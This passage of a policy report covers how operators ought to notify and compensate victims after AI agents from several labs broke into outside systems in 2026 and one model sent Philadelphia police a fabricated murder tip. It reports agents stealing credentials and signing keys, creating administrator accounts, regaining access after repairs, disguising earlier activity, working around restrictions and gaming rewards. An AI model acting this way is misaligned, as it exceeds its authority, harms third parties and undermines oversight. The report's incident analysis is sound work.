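SB 53 doesn't cover the tip either, because the tip injured nobody and the agent wasn't deceiving Anthropic. If the law had applied, Anthropic would have had 15 days from discovering the tip to report it. Anthropic disclosed the tip on 9 October, so the report would have been due by 24 October at the latest. New York's law was not yet in force, and its definition would have excluded the tip anyway.

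In Pennsylvania, it is a crime for a person to pretend to give the police information about an offence while knowing they have none. The agent did something close to this, but the crime requires a person with that knowledge, and there is no sign that anyone at Anthropic knew the agent was sending the tip. This law also doesn't require anyone to correct a false report that somebody else discovers later.

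Under these laws, Anthropic could have left the tip in the site's records permanently. OpenAI's proposed amendment wouldn't have changed that, because the agent used an ordinary public form and had no security controls to bypass. The gap would be more serious if an agent named a real person as the murderer. That person could become a suspect without losing any data, and none of the laws above would require the operator to tell that person or the police that the accusation was invented.

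A duty to correct false information could be fairly simple. An operator that learned its agent had sent a false statement to a public authority would have to tell the authority promptly. Such a rule would cover few incidents, and an operator could usually comply by sending one email.

### What discourages operators from giving notice

An operator that sends a notice may be admitting that its software entered someone's computer without permission. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act makes unauthorised access a crime and lets some victims sue. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, told KQED that the Hugging Face intrusion would probably count as a violation if a foreign state had carried it out.

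The Act generally requires intentional access, which gives an operator a defence that a foreign state would lack. OpenAI, for example, did not intend its agents to enter Hugging Face. Courts have not settled whether an AI model can have the necessary intent, or whether its intent would count as its operator's. The evidence about what models knew is too disputed for either side to be confident of winning on that basis. The defence would also weaken with each incident, since an operator that keeps running the same kind of test with the same faults can't easily claim that it didn't foresee the next intrusion.

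To prove negligence, a victim would have to show that the operator failed to take reasonable care and that this caused the victim's losses, but would not have to show intent. The victim could cite the misunderstanding that left Anthropic's test environments online, or the warnings that OpenAI received before the attack on Hugging Face. But American courts often reject negligence claims for purely financial losses, and many victims would have little else to claim for. Some might still sue, because rebuilding a third of a company's infrastructure is expensive.

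These uncertainties affect what operators tell victims. A lawyer may advise sending a short notice that admits nothing, but the victim needs to know which credentials the agent used and which records it read. Liability policies can add to the problem because they commonly forbid the policyholder to admit fault without the insurer's consent. The Cloud Security Alliance lists liability, legal discovery and insurance among the exposures that autonomous agents create for companies.

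Discovery is the stage of an American lawsuit in which each side must hand over relevant documents. Attorney–client privilege protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice, and a related rule protects material prepared for litigation. Companies therefore often have a law firm hire the forensic investigators, hoping to keep the investigators' report confidential.

A company can't always keep an investigation report confidential by having its lawyers commission it. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a federal court ordered the bank in 2020 to hand over its investigators' report, because the bank would have commissioned a similar report for business reasons even without a lawsuit. The ruling encouraged some companies to keep separate legal and technical investigations, and others to put less in writing. Putting less in writing is bad for victims, who depend on a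 detailed written account.

Privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts. The time of an intrusion doesn't become privileged because the operator told its lawyer about it, and the transcript existed before any lawyer became involved. The operator can therefore give the victim a factual timeline, the relevant tool calls and the list of records while keeping the lawyers' assessment of blame private. However, a court may decide that sharing part of a privileged report waives the protection for more of it, so it is safer to prepare the factual account separately from the beginning.

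Concealing an incident also carries legal risks. Under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a victim generally has two years to sue from the act or from the discovery of the damage, so hiding an intrusion may only postpone the claim. California's Attorney General is investigating the Hugging Face attack, and an operator that concealed another incident from such an investigation could commit a crime even if the incident was an accident. In 2022, a jury convicted Uber's former security chief of obstructing a federal investigation by concealing a data breach. Uber was the victim of that breach, which suggests that a company whose own software broke in shouldn't expect more leniency.

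OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI all notified victims despite these pressures, which is encouraging. But operators that kept quiet would be missing from the record, so these three cases can't show how strong the pressures usually are.

Lawmakers could make notice less risky for operators without removing the victim's right to compensation. In American federal courts, a victim generally can't use a defendant's later repair of a hazard to prove negligence, partly because this rule encourages repairs. A similar rule could prevent victims from using a prompt and accurate notice as an admission of fault, but still let them prove their case with the transcripts and other evidence. It would give operators a reason to be specific, and victims would lose very little.

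### What the federal bills would change

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI, and the White House has so far relied on voluntary commitments, including one on outside auditors. Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). None has become law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, while leaving stronger state laws in place.

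Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement might not have prevented the incidents of 2026, because several occurred in internal tests.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would do the most for affected parties because it would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. If an agent entered a company's database, the company would no longer need to show that anyone intended the intrusion. The draft would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might learn about incidents that the companies would rather not disclose. Most of its measures would not start for 18 months, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not apply until about July 2028.

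Liability would make notices more valuable to victims but more expensive for developers to send. A developer that expected to pay for every intrusion it admitted would have a stronger reason to stay silent when the victim hadn't noticed anything. Congress could counter this by also requiring developers to notify victims and penalizing concealment more heavily than the intrusion itself.

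## When should affected people be told, and what should the notice say?

An operator should usually send a first notice within a day or so of confirming that its agent affected somebody, even if it is still reconstructing the incident. In the 2026 cases with known dates, operators wrote to the people affected within nine days of finding out. Some of them still waited months, because the operators took that long to discover what their agents had done.

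### How long people waited

| Case | First harmful act | Operator found out | Notice | Publication | Act to discovery | Discovery to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11 July | 20 July | 20 July (probable link) | 21 July | 9 days | Same day |
| Anthropic, first three incidents | April (earliest) | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | 85 to 114 days | 3 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | January | August | By 9 September | 9 September | 6 to 8 months | Up to 39 days |
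| AISI | 25 July | 28 July | By 4 August | 4 August | 3 days | Up to 7 days |
| Anthropic, Philadelphia tip | 18 July | 28 September | 7 October | 9 October | 72 days | 9 days |

AISI doesn't date its notices, but it told GitHub before publishing its report, which came out on 4 August according to Anthropic.

In Anthropic's cases, almost all of the delay came before it discovered the incidents. Those affected by the earliest of the first three incidents went at least 88 days without a notice, and Anthropic didn't know about the incident for at least 85 of those days. Notifying them on the day of discovery would have shortened the wait by three days, while a weekly search that caught the incident would have shortened it by about 11 weeks.

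The time between discovery and notice still matters, because the operator now knows that somebody may be at risk and can act. Anthropic identified its three incidents on a Friday and wrote to the organisations the following Monday. That is quick, but Claude had got in through weaknesses such as poor passwords, which a criminal could have found that weekend.

Anthropic had still not reached one organisation by 30 July. It first reported having notified everyone on 9 September, so reaching that organisation may have taken up to six more weeks.

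### The false tip to the Philadelphia police

Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the tip while doing example tasks it had invented for random web pages. According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), its instructions forbade it to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

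The model submitted the tip at 11:27 p.m. on Saturday 18 July. It claimed to have seen "someone matching the description" near a street named on the page, and asked the police to get in touch. The page contained no description of the perpetrator, as Anthropic noted in a passage cited by Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The model also left the contact fields blank, so a detective who took the tip seriously would have had to search for a nonexistent witness.

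Luckily, the tip went to spam and did not reach homicide investigators, though ABC News reports that officials did not explain why it was marked as spam. Until the police checked, Anthropic had no way of knowing that the tip had not reached investigators.

Anthropic found the tip on 28 September. It told the police on Wednesday 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and said it planned to publish a report that Friday, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026) reports that police officials also met Anthropic's representatives. Anthropic's report dates the notice to 8 October, "as soon as our technical review was complete". Bot Mutiny cites a TechCrunch report that the meeting took place on 8 October, so Anthropic may have given the date of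 the meeting and the police the date of the first message.

The police said the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting" the incident was unacceptable. They added that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that companies must stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. They saw no sign that anyone had breached their systems, but did not think this made the fabricated tip less serious.

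The police's complaint covers two delays, one before Anthropic discovered the false tip and one after. The first is easier to excuse, because one form submission is hard to find among a very large number of runs, and Anthropic's July search had covered only hacking exercises. The nine days after discovery are harder to justify. The police needed the name of the site, the time, the text of the tip and a statement that an AI model had invented it, all of which Anthropic could get from the run's records. Checking that the form was real and that the harness had sent it might take a day or two. Anthropic was also handling several other cases, and a mistaken notice would have given the police more false information, but neither seems to explain a delay of more than a week.

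Anthropic thinks Claude was probably producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, though it warns that its view may change. It attributes most of the behaviour in its October report to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping. The tip doesn't fit that description well, because nothing had blocked the model. A rule against submitting forms to real organisations would have addressed the problem more directly.

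### The other websites

The other cases that Anthropic disclosed on 9 October involved different kinds of harm, so their owners needed different information. Bot Mutiny describes three of them:

| Where Claude acted | What it did | What the owner needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| A university's server | Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool it needed for a scientific analysis, so it used a flaw in a script to run its own commands | Which script has the flaw, every command, and any files left behind |
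| A local government's property map | Claude Mythos 5 found working access tokens in a settings file and used them to send requests straight to the server behind the map | Which tokens to replace, and what the server returned |
| A state agency's database | Claude Mythos 5 took a token from a public dashboard during a researcher's statistics project and ran queries without paying the required fee | Which token to replace, and how much data Claude obtained |

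Fortune reports another case, in which a Claude model submitted forms to a government website when it should have stopped before submitting them. The agency would need a copy or the reference number of each form, because staff might otherwise process the form as a genuine request.

Anthropic adds that, to its knowledge, none of these cases involved customer data. That may be right, but the owners can judge that better. All three cases in the table also exposed a weakness that anyone else could use, which is a good reason to notify the owners promptly even when the agent did little damage.

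In a comparable case, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into the websites of three real companies during a security test in May. Google says that the model stopped each time. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a 19 September report in The Verge, Google did not disclose the incident until the Wall Street Journal approached it. The public learned of it about four months after the test, but the companies may have been told much sooner, so publication dates alone are a poor guide to how promptly operators tell the people affected.

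### Early notice or accurate notice?

Waiting lets an operator check its facts, and several initial reports in 2026 were incomplete. Anthropic's July report, for example, left out the bulk download and the deletion in the Opus 4.7 incident, and OpenAI took a week to add the four accounts on other services.

These corrections aren't a strong reason to delay notices. A company that knew in July that an agent had been inside its database could change its passwords, save its logs and check its backups, whichever version of the details was right. Saving the logs is particularly urgent because the company may delete them on a schedule, and just over six weeks passed between Anthropic's first notices and its fuller account.

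Telling people too late can also do much more harm than telling them unnecessarily. Suppose an agent exposes a password, and each day there is a 2 per cent chance that someone misuses it. After nine days, the chance that someone has misused it is about 17 per cent (1 − 0.98⁹). Changing a password that turns out to have been safe might take an hour.

Once an operator has stopped its own agent, a good reason for a short delay is to make sure that the notice goes to the right organisation, since Opus 4.7 itself confused two companies with similar names. In an ordinary breach, investigators sometimes hold back a warning because it could alert an intruder who is still inside, but that reason doesn't apply when the agent has been stopped.

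An operator can reduce the harm from mistakes in an early notice by describing what the agent had access to as well as what it appears to have done. If the operator's first notice says that the agent could read and change every row in a database, the company receiving it will know to look for deleted records, even if the operator hasn't found any yet. The operator should avoid phrases such as "limited access" until it has finished checking, because a busy recipient may conclude that they don't need to do anything.

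Sending the information in stages usually makes sense, and the GDPR already allows this for reports to regulators. OpenAI did it on a small scale when it told Hugging Face on 20 July that their incidents were probably linked, before it had confirmed everything.

Hugging Face's public disclosure of 16 July is a useful model for the first stage, even though the company was the victim and didn't yet know whose agents were responsible. It reported that an intruder had reached some internal datasets and several credentials, and that it was still assessing whether partner or customer data was affected. It advised users to replace their access tokens and review recent activity, gave a contact email address, and promised to contact affected parties directly. It had verified that its published software was clean, but said only that it had found no evidence of tampering with public models and datasets,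 a distinction that helps readers judge how much to rely on each statement. The main omission was a precise start time, which users could have used to decide how far back to look.

An operator could send the first notice within a day, then follow it with a full list of actions and records when the reconstruction is done. Each message should include the date and what has changed since the last one. The operator should send corrections directly to every recipient, because someone who has already read a web page has little reason to check it again.

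### What to put in a notice

A useful notice gives the recipient enough detail to search its own records and act without having to write back first:

| Item | What to include | What the recipient can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Times | First and last contact, in UTC | Search the right part of its logs |
| Systems | Domain names, addresses and accounts the agent used | Isolate the right machines |
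| Actions | Everything the agent read, changed, created, deleted or sent, and any attempts that may have failed | Look for damage |
| Data seen | Which records, and how many people they concern | Work out whom it has to tell |
| Indicators of compromise | Source addresses, file hashes and account names | Find activity that the operator missed |
| Transcript extracts | The relevant tool calls and what they returned | Check the operator's summary |
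| Steps to take | The most urgent first | Start before reading the rest |
| Unknowns | Open questions and the date of the next message | Avoid assuming that it is safe |
| Contact | A person or team, and a way to confirm that the message is real | Ask questions and report what it finds |

An operator should remove other victims' data from the extracts and leave working passwords out of emails. It can name the account instead and let the owner find the password.

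Here is an invented notice to a small company whose database an agent entered:

> Subject: Our AI agent entered your booking database on 3 March
>
> On 3 March 2026, between 09:12 and 09:47 UTC, an AI agent that Northgate Labs was testing logged in to your database at bookings.harbourcycles.example without permission. We discovered this yesterday, 5 March, and have stopped the agent.
>
> Please do three things today. Change the password for the account "reports", which the agent found in a public file. Disable the account "svc-backup", which the agent created. Save your logs from 1 March onwards, because our own records may be incomplete.
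>
> The agent read the names, email addresses and phone numbers of 212 customers. It also moved booking 50871 from 4 March to 14 March. It connected from 198.51.100.20. We have a list of its 14 queries and what your database returned, and will agree a secure way to send it to you.
>
> We don't yet know whether the agent copied the customer records elsewhere, or whether two other runs that day reached your system. We will write again by 9 March, even if we have learned nothing new.
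>
> To check that this message is genuine, find our main telephone number yourself, call it and ask for the incident team, quoting case 317. We will never ask you for a password.

Urgent steps should come near the top of the notice because the recipient may not read to the end. The notice should include even small changes, since a customer whose booking was altered may already have turned up on the wrong day. If the notice mentions "svc-backup", the company can look for that name in its own system to confirm that the message is real.

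A notice about a false statement can be much shorter. For the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic would have needed only to identify the submission, say that a model had invented it, ask the police to disregard it and give a contact for questions.

The bicycle company would then have to write to its 212 customers in plainer language. *You "Might" Be Affected* (Zou, Danino and colleagues, 2019) analysed 161 breach notices to consumers and found them long and hard to read. Many played down the chance that the reader was affected, or the possible consequences. The bicycle company's customers mainly need to know which of their details the agent read and whether to expect suspicious calls.

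### Do notices work?

Researchers have not yet tested notices about AI agents, but they have found that notices about data breaches and insecure systems have real but mostly small effects.

American states adopted data breach notification laws in different years. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) used these differences to compare identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission across states from 2002 to 2009. It estimated that the laws reduced identity theft caused by breaches by an average of 6.1 per cent. Consumers might have protected themselves after reading the notices, companies might have improved their security to avoid having to send any, or both, and the estimate can't separate these effects. It is also only loosely relevant to AI agents, since an agent that copies a customer list during a test isn't trying to commit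 identity theft.

Two studies from 2016 are closer to an operator's problem, because they measured whether people fixed their systems after a stranger wrote to them. In *You've Got Vulnerability*, Li, Durumeric and colleagues notified thousands of network owners about weaknesses such as exposed industrial control systems and missing firewall rules. They varied the recipient, the amount of detail and the language, and compared the results with those of a group that received no notice. Detailed messages sent directly to the network's listed contact worked best, leading an additional 11 per cent of contacts to act. Most contacts still did nothing, many of those who acted fixed only part of the problem, and reminders did not help.

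Stock, Pellegrino and colleagues, in *Hey, You Have a Problem*, studied more than 44,000 vulnerable websites and found that delivery was the main obstacle to notification. They sent 35,832 reports, of which only 2,064, or 5.8 per cent, reached a recipient. Owners who read the report fixed about 40 per cent of the problems, which suggests that roughly 2 per cent of all reports ended up being read and leading to a fix. Better delivery would presumably help a great deal, though perhaps less than these figures suggest, because owners who read their security email may also be unusually careful.

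The same group tried again in *Didn't You Hear Me?* (2018), with more than 24,000 domains. Spam filters and distrust of the sender hindered the notifications. The researchers also tried social media and the telephone but did not find a clearly better channel.

A later experiment, covering 4,754 websites with a privacy misconfiguration, had much better results. In *Effective Notification Campaigns on the Web*, Maass, Stöver and colleagues (2021) report that 56.6 per cent of the owners they notified fixed the problem, compared with 9.2 per cent of those who received no notice. The rate was 76.3 per cent for letters from a legal research group that described the problem as a legal one, and 33.9 per cent for emails from computer scientists that described it as a privacy issue. The problem exposed owners to legal liability and was probably easier to fix than a break-in, so an operator shouldn't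 expect the same success. Still, the results suggest that a notice works better when it looks official and makes clear what could happen if the recipient ignores it.

Operators also have fewer recipients to reach than these researchers, who had to write to thousands of strangers at once. Anthropic, for example, had three organisations to reach in July. With so few, staff can telephone each one, send a letter by courier and keep trying until a person replies.

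### Getting through and being believed

A notice looks a lot like a scam when an AI company writes to say that its software broke into your database and you should change your passwords at once. The maintainers in the AISI case had even more reason to be suspicious, because an agent had just sent them messages from invented people. AISI worked with GitHub to notify GitHub's users, which was sensible because they already had a relationship with GitHub.

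An operator writing directly can include a detail that the recipient can verify privately, such as the name of an account the agent created. The first message should avoid links and attachments, and it should let the recipient confirm the case by calling a phone number they look up themselves. These precautions make the notice slightly less convenient, but they should make the recipient less likely to delete it as fraud.

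The operator should plan other ways to reach the organisation in case nobody replies. It could start with the security contact on the organisation's website, then telephone the main office within a few hours. After a day without a human reply, it could ask the hosting company or domain registrar to pass on a message. An automatic reply shouldn't count as contact, because it doesn't show that anyone has read the notice.

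National response teams can also help. These teams, usually government-backed, receive reports of security problems and pass warnings to the organisations concerned. A small company is more likely to trust its own country's team than an unfamiliar foreign laboratory, and the team may know whom to call. But Li and colleagues got better results by writing directly to network contacts than by going through response teams, which had no obligation to forward the warnings quickly. An operator should therefore keep trying to reach the affected organisations itself while also contacting a team, and should ask the team whether it has spoken to anyone.

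The operator doesn't have to give every go-between the full notice. A hosting company may need only an address, a time and a request to have its customer call. If these attempts to reach the affected organisation fail, the operator can publish the indicators of compromise without naming the organisation, so that it can recognise that it was affected.

### Should the operator name the victims?

Anthropic left the organisations' names out of its October report and gave fewer details about each case than it otherwise would have. Leaving names out protects systems that still have flaws. It may also make organisations more willing to help an investigation, because they needn't fear that the operator will embarrass them in public.

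But withholding a company's name means its customers can't tell whether their data was involved, and outsiders can't easily compare the operator's account with the victim's. The Philadelphia police chose to identify themselves, and their statement gave the exact time of the tip and the date Anthropic told them it had found the tip. Readers could then see that Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to notify the police.

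A reasonable default is to let an affected organisation decide whether the operator names it in public. But the organisation shouldn't be able to stop its customers from learning that an agent read their data. If it refuses to tell them and the operator has their contact details, the operator should consider writing to them itself, after taking legal advice about using those details. The case for naming public bodies is stronger once they have fixed any flaw, because residents have an interest in knowing when an agent has sent false information to their police or used their government's systems without permission.

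## How is the damage repaired?

Repair starts with anything that could still give someone access, usually stolen passwords and keys. The operator and the affected party then remove what the agent left behind, rebuild machines they can't trust, fix the flaws it used, correct false information and deal with copied data. Finally, the affected party checks the result. One organisation can rarely do all of this. In the Hugging Face case, only Hugging Face could replace its own credentials, only OpenAI had the transcripts showing what its agents had copied, and JFrog had to fix its own product.

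### Stolen credentials

The owner of a stolen credential should cancel it at once, but issue the replacement only to a machine that the intruder doesn't control. Otherwise the intruder can read the new one too. Hugging Face decided to replace other credentials as a precaution, not just those it knew were affected. That seems right, because OpenAI says the agents had collected credentials for Hugging Face's private network, several cloud services, its code repositories and its staff messaging platform.

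Signing keys, which a service uses to mark login tokens as genuine, need particular care because anyone who has one can make new tokens that the service will accept. On 13 July, agents stole such a key from OpenAI's internal package service. Even if OpenAI had cancelled every token and deleted every account the agents had made, they could have made new tokens and got back in while the key still worked.

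On 19 July, agents in a separate run, using a different internal model, found key material and code that the earlier agents had left in a part of the service that needed no login. They used these to regain administrator access, and the material saved them most of the work of doing so. OpenAI hadn't yet tried to repair the damage because it didn't know about the theft.

On 9 July, agents also obtained tokens that were valid for a year. They tried to use them to gain administrator access and failed. Still, a token that lasts a year can outlast an investigation if nobody cancels it.

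### Removing what the agents left

In the first hours of 20 July, OpenAI's responders shut down six pods that agents had created, disabled 311 repositories and removed 22 administrator accounts. A pod is a group of programs that a cluster of servers runs as a unit. The repositories were storage areas in the package service that the agents had used as a message board.

Responders can only remove what they find. Suppose agents have created 22 administrator accounts and responders have a 98 per cent chance of spotting each one. They will miss at least one about 36 per cent of the time (1 − 0.98²²), and an intruder needs only one to get back in. This is a good reason to rebuild a badly compromised system even after a careful clean-up.

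When an agent leaves artefacts on somebody else's platform, the operator needs the platform's help to remove them. AISI worked with GitHub to remove what its agents had left there, and GitHub confirmed that some of the activity had broken its terms of service. One agent had posted public messages that later agents followed to reuse accounts, and anyone else could have read them too. Deleting the messages without disabling the accounts would therefore not have been enough.

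Responders may also need a platform's edit history. When someone publicly challenged the malicious code, AISI's agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A responder who checked only the current version of each page might have failed to remove some of it.

Removal also can't undo what has already happened. When PyPI took down Claude's malicious package, it stopped new downloads from the registry, but the owners of the 15 systems that had already run the package had to check those systems themselves.

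### Rebuilding and patching

Hugging Face rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean images, which are known-good copies of a machine's software. The figure comes from the Cloud Security Alliance's post-mortem, which the team that handled the incident reviewed, according to SANS. Red Sky Alliance's *Rebuilding Hugging Face*, a repost of an article in The Register, adds that the team rebuilt any system it had doubts about. In many cases, tearing down a whole cluster was the safest way to contain the attack.

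The Cloud Security Alliance lists "immutable infrastructure" among the measures that worked. Staff who follow this approach always replace a running machine from a fixed image instead of repairing it, so they already have the tools for a large rebuild. A small company whose one server was set up by hand years ago will find rebuilding much harder and may need the operator to pay for help.

The images used to rebuild machines have to be trustworthy. At OpenAI, agents replaced the package service's copy of a trusted software image with their own version, under the same name. OpenAI found no evidence that anything ran it, but anyone who had rebuilt a machine from that copy would have installed the agents' software. Responders can avoid this by comparing each image's hash with one recorded before the incident and stored where the agent couldn't reach it.

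OpenAI reinstalled the machines it knew were compromised and began rebuilding the whole cluster, including its database and storage. It also removed the package service from the research environment. The repair in early July was much smaller. Responders had rebuilt the service and blocked the routes that agents were known to have used. That repair worked as intended at first, and the agents' next three attempts to reach outside addresses failed, but the agents then found another route.

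Software makers also have to fix the flaws in their products. OpenAI reported one flaw to JFrog on 6 July, before the intrusion into Hugging Face. It later reported others and helped JFrog reproduce them and test the patches. Other JFrog customers are protected only once they install the new version. Hugging Face closed the two weaknesses in its dataset processing that had let the agents in.

### Correcting records and false statements

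In the invented notice to the bicycle company, the agent had moved one customer's booking. The company would do better to use the transcript to reverse that one change, because restoring its database from a backup made before the intrusion would erase every real booking made since. The customer may also need an apology and perhaps a refund.

False statements can spread beyond where the agent made them. The Philadelphia tip stayed in a spam folder, so the police could label it as false and leave it there. If a detective had copied it into a case file, deleting the original would have left the copy in use. An operator should ask the recipient where a false statement went and offer a written correction to attach to each copy.

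When people have already read a false statement, a public correction may be a better remedy than deletion. In the AISI case, a fake reviewer contradicted Sinan Can Demir's warning about the malicious code. Removing the fake review would stop it misleading new readers, but earlier readers might still think Demir was wrong. A short public note in the same discussion would do more for his reputation.

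### Copied data

The agents that attacked Hugging Face left data in many places. OpenAI's technical report mentions at least these:

| Where the data went | What the agents put there | Who could remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Public datasets on Hugging Face | Rows from a private dataset and an encrypted private archive | Hugging Face |
| An uninvolved person's storage account | Credentials and responses from Hugging Face's services | The account's owner or the storage company |
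| OpenAI's package service | Live Hugging Face credentials | OpenAI |
| Public text-sharing sites | Results of the agents' requests | The sites' operators |

The transcripts are another likely place, because they store what tools returned to the agents.

Encryption may not have protected the public copies well. Red Sky Alliance reports that the agents often left their encryption keys behind, so someone who downloaded an encrypted file might be able to open it. Nobody can recall a file that strangers have downloaded. People can change stolen passwords, and test makers can write new questions, but people whose private messages leaked can only be warned.

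It also took time to establish whose data the agents had copied. In late July, SANS relayed a statement from Hugging Face that no user data had been taken. OpenAI later reported that an agent had downloaded a 731-megabyte private file from a user's account. Either Hugging Face's statement was wrong or it used "user data" in a narrow sense. The file's owner has good reason to ask OpenAI whether it still has a copy.

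OpenAI started a controlled process to preserve and remove the public files in the storage account. It isn't publicly clear whether OpenAI still has other copies of Hugging Face's data, or when it would delete them.

Deleting everything immediately would be a mistake, because the operator needs the transcripts to tell victims what the agent read, and investigators may need them to check the operator's account. California's Attorney General is investigating the Hugging Face attack, so OpenAI probably has to keep relevant records for now. An operator that destroys evidence of its agent's intrusion will also look as though it has something to hide. But the people in those records never agreed to let an AI company keep their data, and every extra copy could leak.

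An operator can meet most of both needs by separating the private data from the rest of the transcript:

- **Sealed storage.** The operator records a hash of the original transcript, encrypts it and moves it away from its research systems. Two people must approve each opening, and a log records who opened it and why. If the operator encrypts each victim's data with a different key, it can later destroy one key and make that victim's data unreadable, including in backups, without losing the rest.
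- **Redaction.** Most investigators work from a copy in which labels replace the private details. The same person should get the same label throughout, such as "customer 17", so that investigators can see when the agent returned to that person's record. Searching for names and email addresses will miss data that the agent compressed or encrypted, so someone has to decode it first.
- **Dated deletion.** The operator gives the victim a date for deleting the sealed data, perhaps 90 days after the victim has received its own copy. If a court or regulator requires the operator to keep the data longer, it tells the victim and sets a new date.

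Redaction also matters if OpenAI makes the agents' traces public. Constantin (2026), in *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI to release the traces so that the whole research community could study them. This would be useful, but the unredacted traces probably contain Hugging Face users' private data, and those users should have a say before anyone publishes it.

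### Keeping copied data out of training

An AI developer has to stop its models from learning from the stolen data. In reinforcement learning, a stolen answer that earns a reward can affect the model before anyone discovers the theft. The attack on Hugging Face came from evaluation runs, which normally measure a model without changing it. But one of the earlier agents that used an exposed Hugging Face credential did so during a training run in May.

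Stored transcripts are another risk, because developers may reuse them to train later models or monitoring software. Public copies could also end up in the training data of any developer that scrapes the web.

It is safer to put the sealed incident transcripts where training jobs have no permission to read them than to rely on telling staff not to train on them. Anthropic works hard to avoid training on its models' chains of thought, yet it found that several misconfigurations had caused a fraction of its runs to do so. The developer can also add a unique marker string to each transcript and have its training software reject any file that contains one, which would catch many exported copies.

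If a model has already trained on the data, deleting the files won't change the model. The surest remedy is to return to a version saved before the training began. Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview in February, though it did so because it saw signs that the model was learning to game its rewards. That was a small loss, but discarding several months of training might be impractical. If the data consists of a few hundred email addresses, a developer could reasonably start by testing whether the model can reproduce them.

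### Restricting the models

Rebuilding servers leaves the models that broke into them unchanged. OpenAI notes that some of the agents that set up the new message board in July came from a model that was in training while the old board existed. The model may have repeated a habit from that period on the rebuilt service.

On 20 July, OpenAI blocked the ExploitGym evaluation from running. Over the following days, it shut down the family of research models involved and locked its weights. On 25 July, it stopped all training and use of the main research model and of models derived from it, which might have inherited its behaviour. It also moved the saved versions to restricted storage, removed available copies from their original locations and began re-encrypting the models with new keys.

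OpenAI, however, kept the commercial version of GPT-5.6 Sol available. The tested version had reduced safeguards. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the instructions and harness from its coding product could cut attacks on out-of-scope infrastructure to less than 1 per cent of the earlier rate. That supports keeping the product on sale, though OpenAI ran the experiments itself and has a commercial interest in the result.

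AISI disabled internal access to its most capable models on the day it discovered its incident. Anthropic mainly restricted the settings in which its models ran. It paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Most training had resumed by 31 August, but some environments stayed closed until staff could review them by hand. Selected partners still had access to Claude Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and Anthropic was drawing up extra rules for those partners.

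### Confirming the repair

An operator can't declare somebody else's system repaired. It should give the affected party a list of repairs and a way to check each one. For the bicycle company, the list might be:

| Repair | How to check it |
|---|---|
| Change the password for "reports" | The company confirms that the old password fails |
| Remove the account "svc-backup" | The company looks for other accounts or scheduled jobs that it created |
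| Correct the booking | The customer confirms the new arrangement |
| Delete the 212 customers' details | Northgate Labs confirms the deletion date and names anyone else with a copy |

The company should test the old password itself, because Northgate has no permission to log in. The deletion is the hardest item to verify. The company can't see inside Northgate's storage, so it may have to rely on an outside auditor.

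OpenAI plans to specify who can approve restoring systems after an incident involving a misbehaving model. That makes sense for its own systems, but when the affected system belongs to someone else, the owner should decide when it is safe to resume. The operator should keep its contact line open in case the owner later finds something they both missed.

### Who pays?

Hugging Face seems to have paid for its own rebuild, at least initially. ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that on 25 July, after meeting OpenAI executives, Delangue asked for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences. According to Constantin, he did not ask for cash or threaten to sue as part of the request. OpenAI had not agreed by 27 July, and there is no public sign that it has since paid Hugging Face anything.

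It is hard to judge whether $100 million is reasonable, because Hugging Face has not published what the attack cost it. OpenAI would probably spend less than the market price to provide the computing power. Meeting the request would also do little for other affected parties, such as the person whose storage account the agents used or the customer whose service on Modal they used as a base.

A lawsuit over the attack seeks a court order to stop OpenAI's agents from hacking again (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again*). OpenAI calls the suit meritless. The order might prevent future attacks, but it would not by itself compensate anyone for this one.

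Insurance could cover some of the costs. A victim with a cyber policy would normally claim for the investigation and the rebuild, and its insurer might then try to recover the money from the operator. But some policies may describe the intruder in terms that don't clearly fit an agent nobody told to attack, which could complicate a claim. No insurer is publicly known to have paid for any of the 2026 incidents.

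Most victims would have much smaller bills than Hugging Face. If the owners of the 15 systems that ran Claude's package spent 20 hours checking each one, at $100 an hour, the total would be $30,000. A large AI developer could easily afford that, and might otherwise spend it on lawyers. After checking with its own insurer, an operator could offer in its first notice to repay reasonable costs without admitting fault. Cost would then be less likely to keep small victims from doing the checks.

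## Who checks the operator's account?

Affected parties learn most of what they know about an incident from the operator. The operator holds the transcripts, decides which runs to search and chooses what to publish. It also has an incentive to make the incident look minor, because a serious one can bring lawsuits, new rules and lost customers. Its account can mislead without containing a lie. For example, the operator might stop searching early, or report how many database rows its agent read without mentioning that the agent could have changed all of them.

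OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all asked METR for an outside review, but so far only the review of OpenAI has produced a public report on an incident.

### The review of OpenAI

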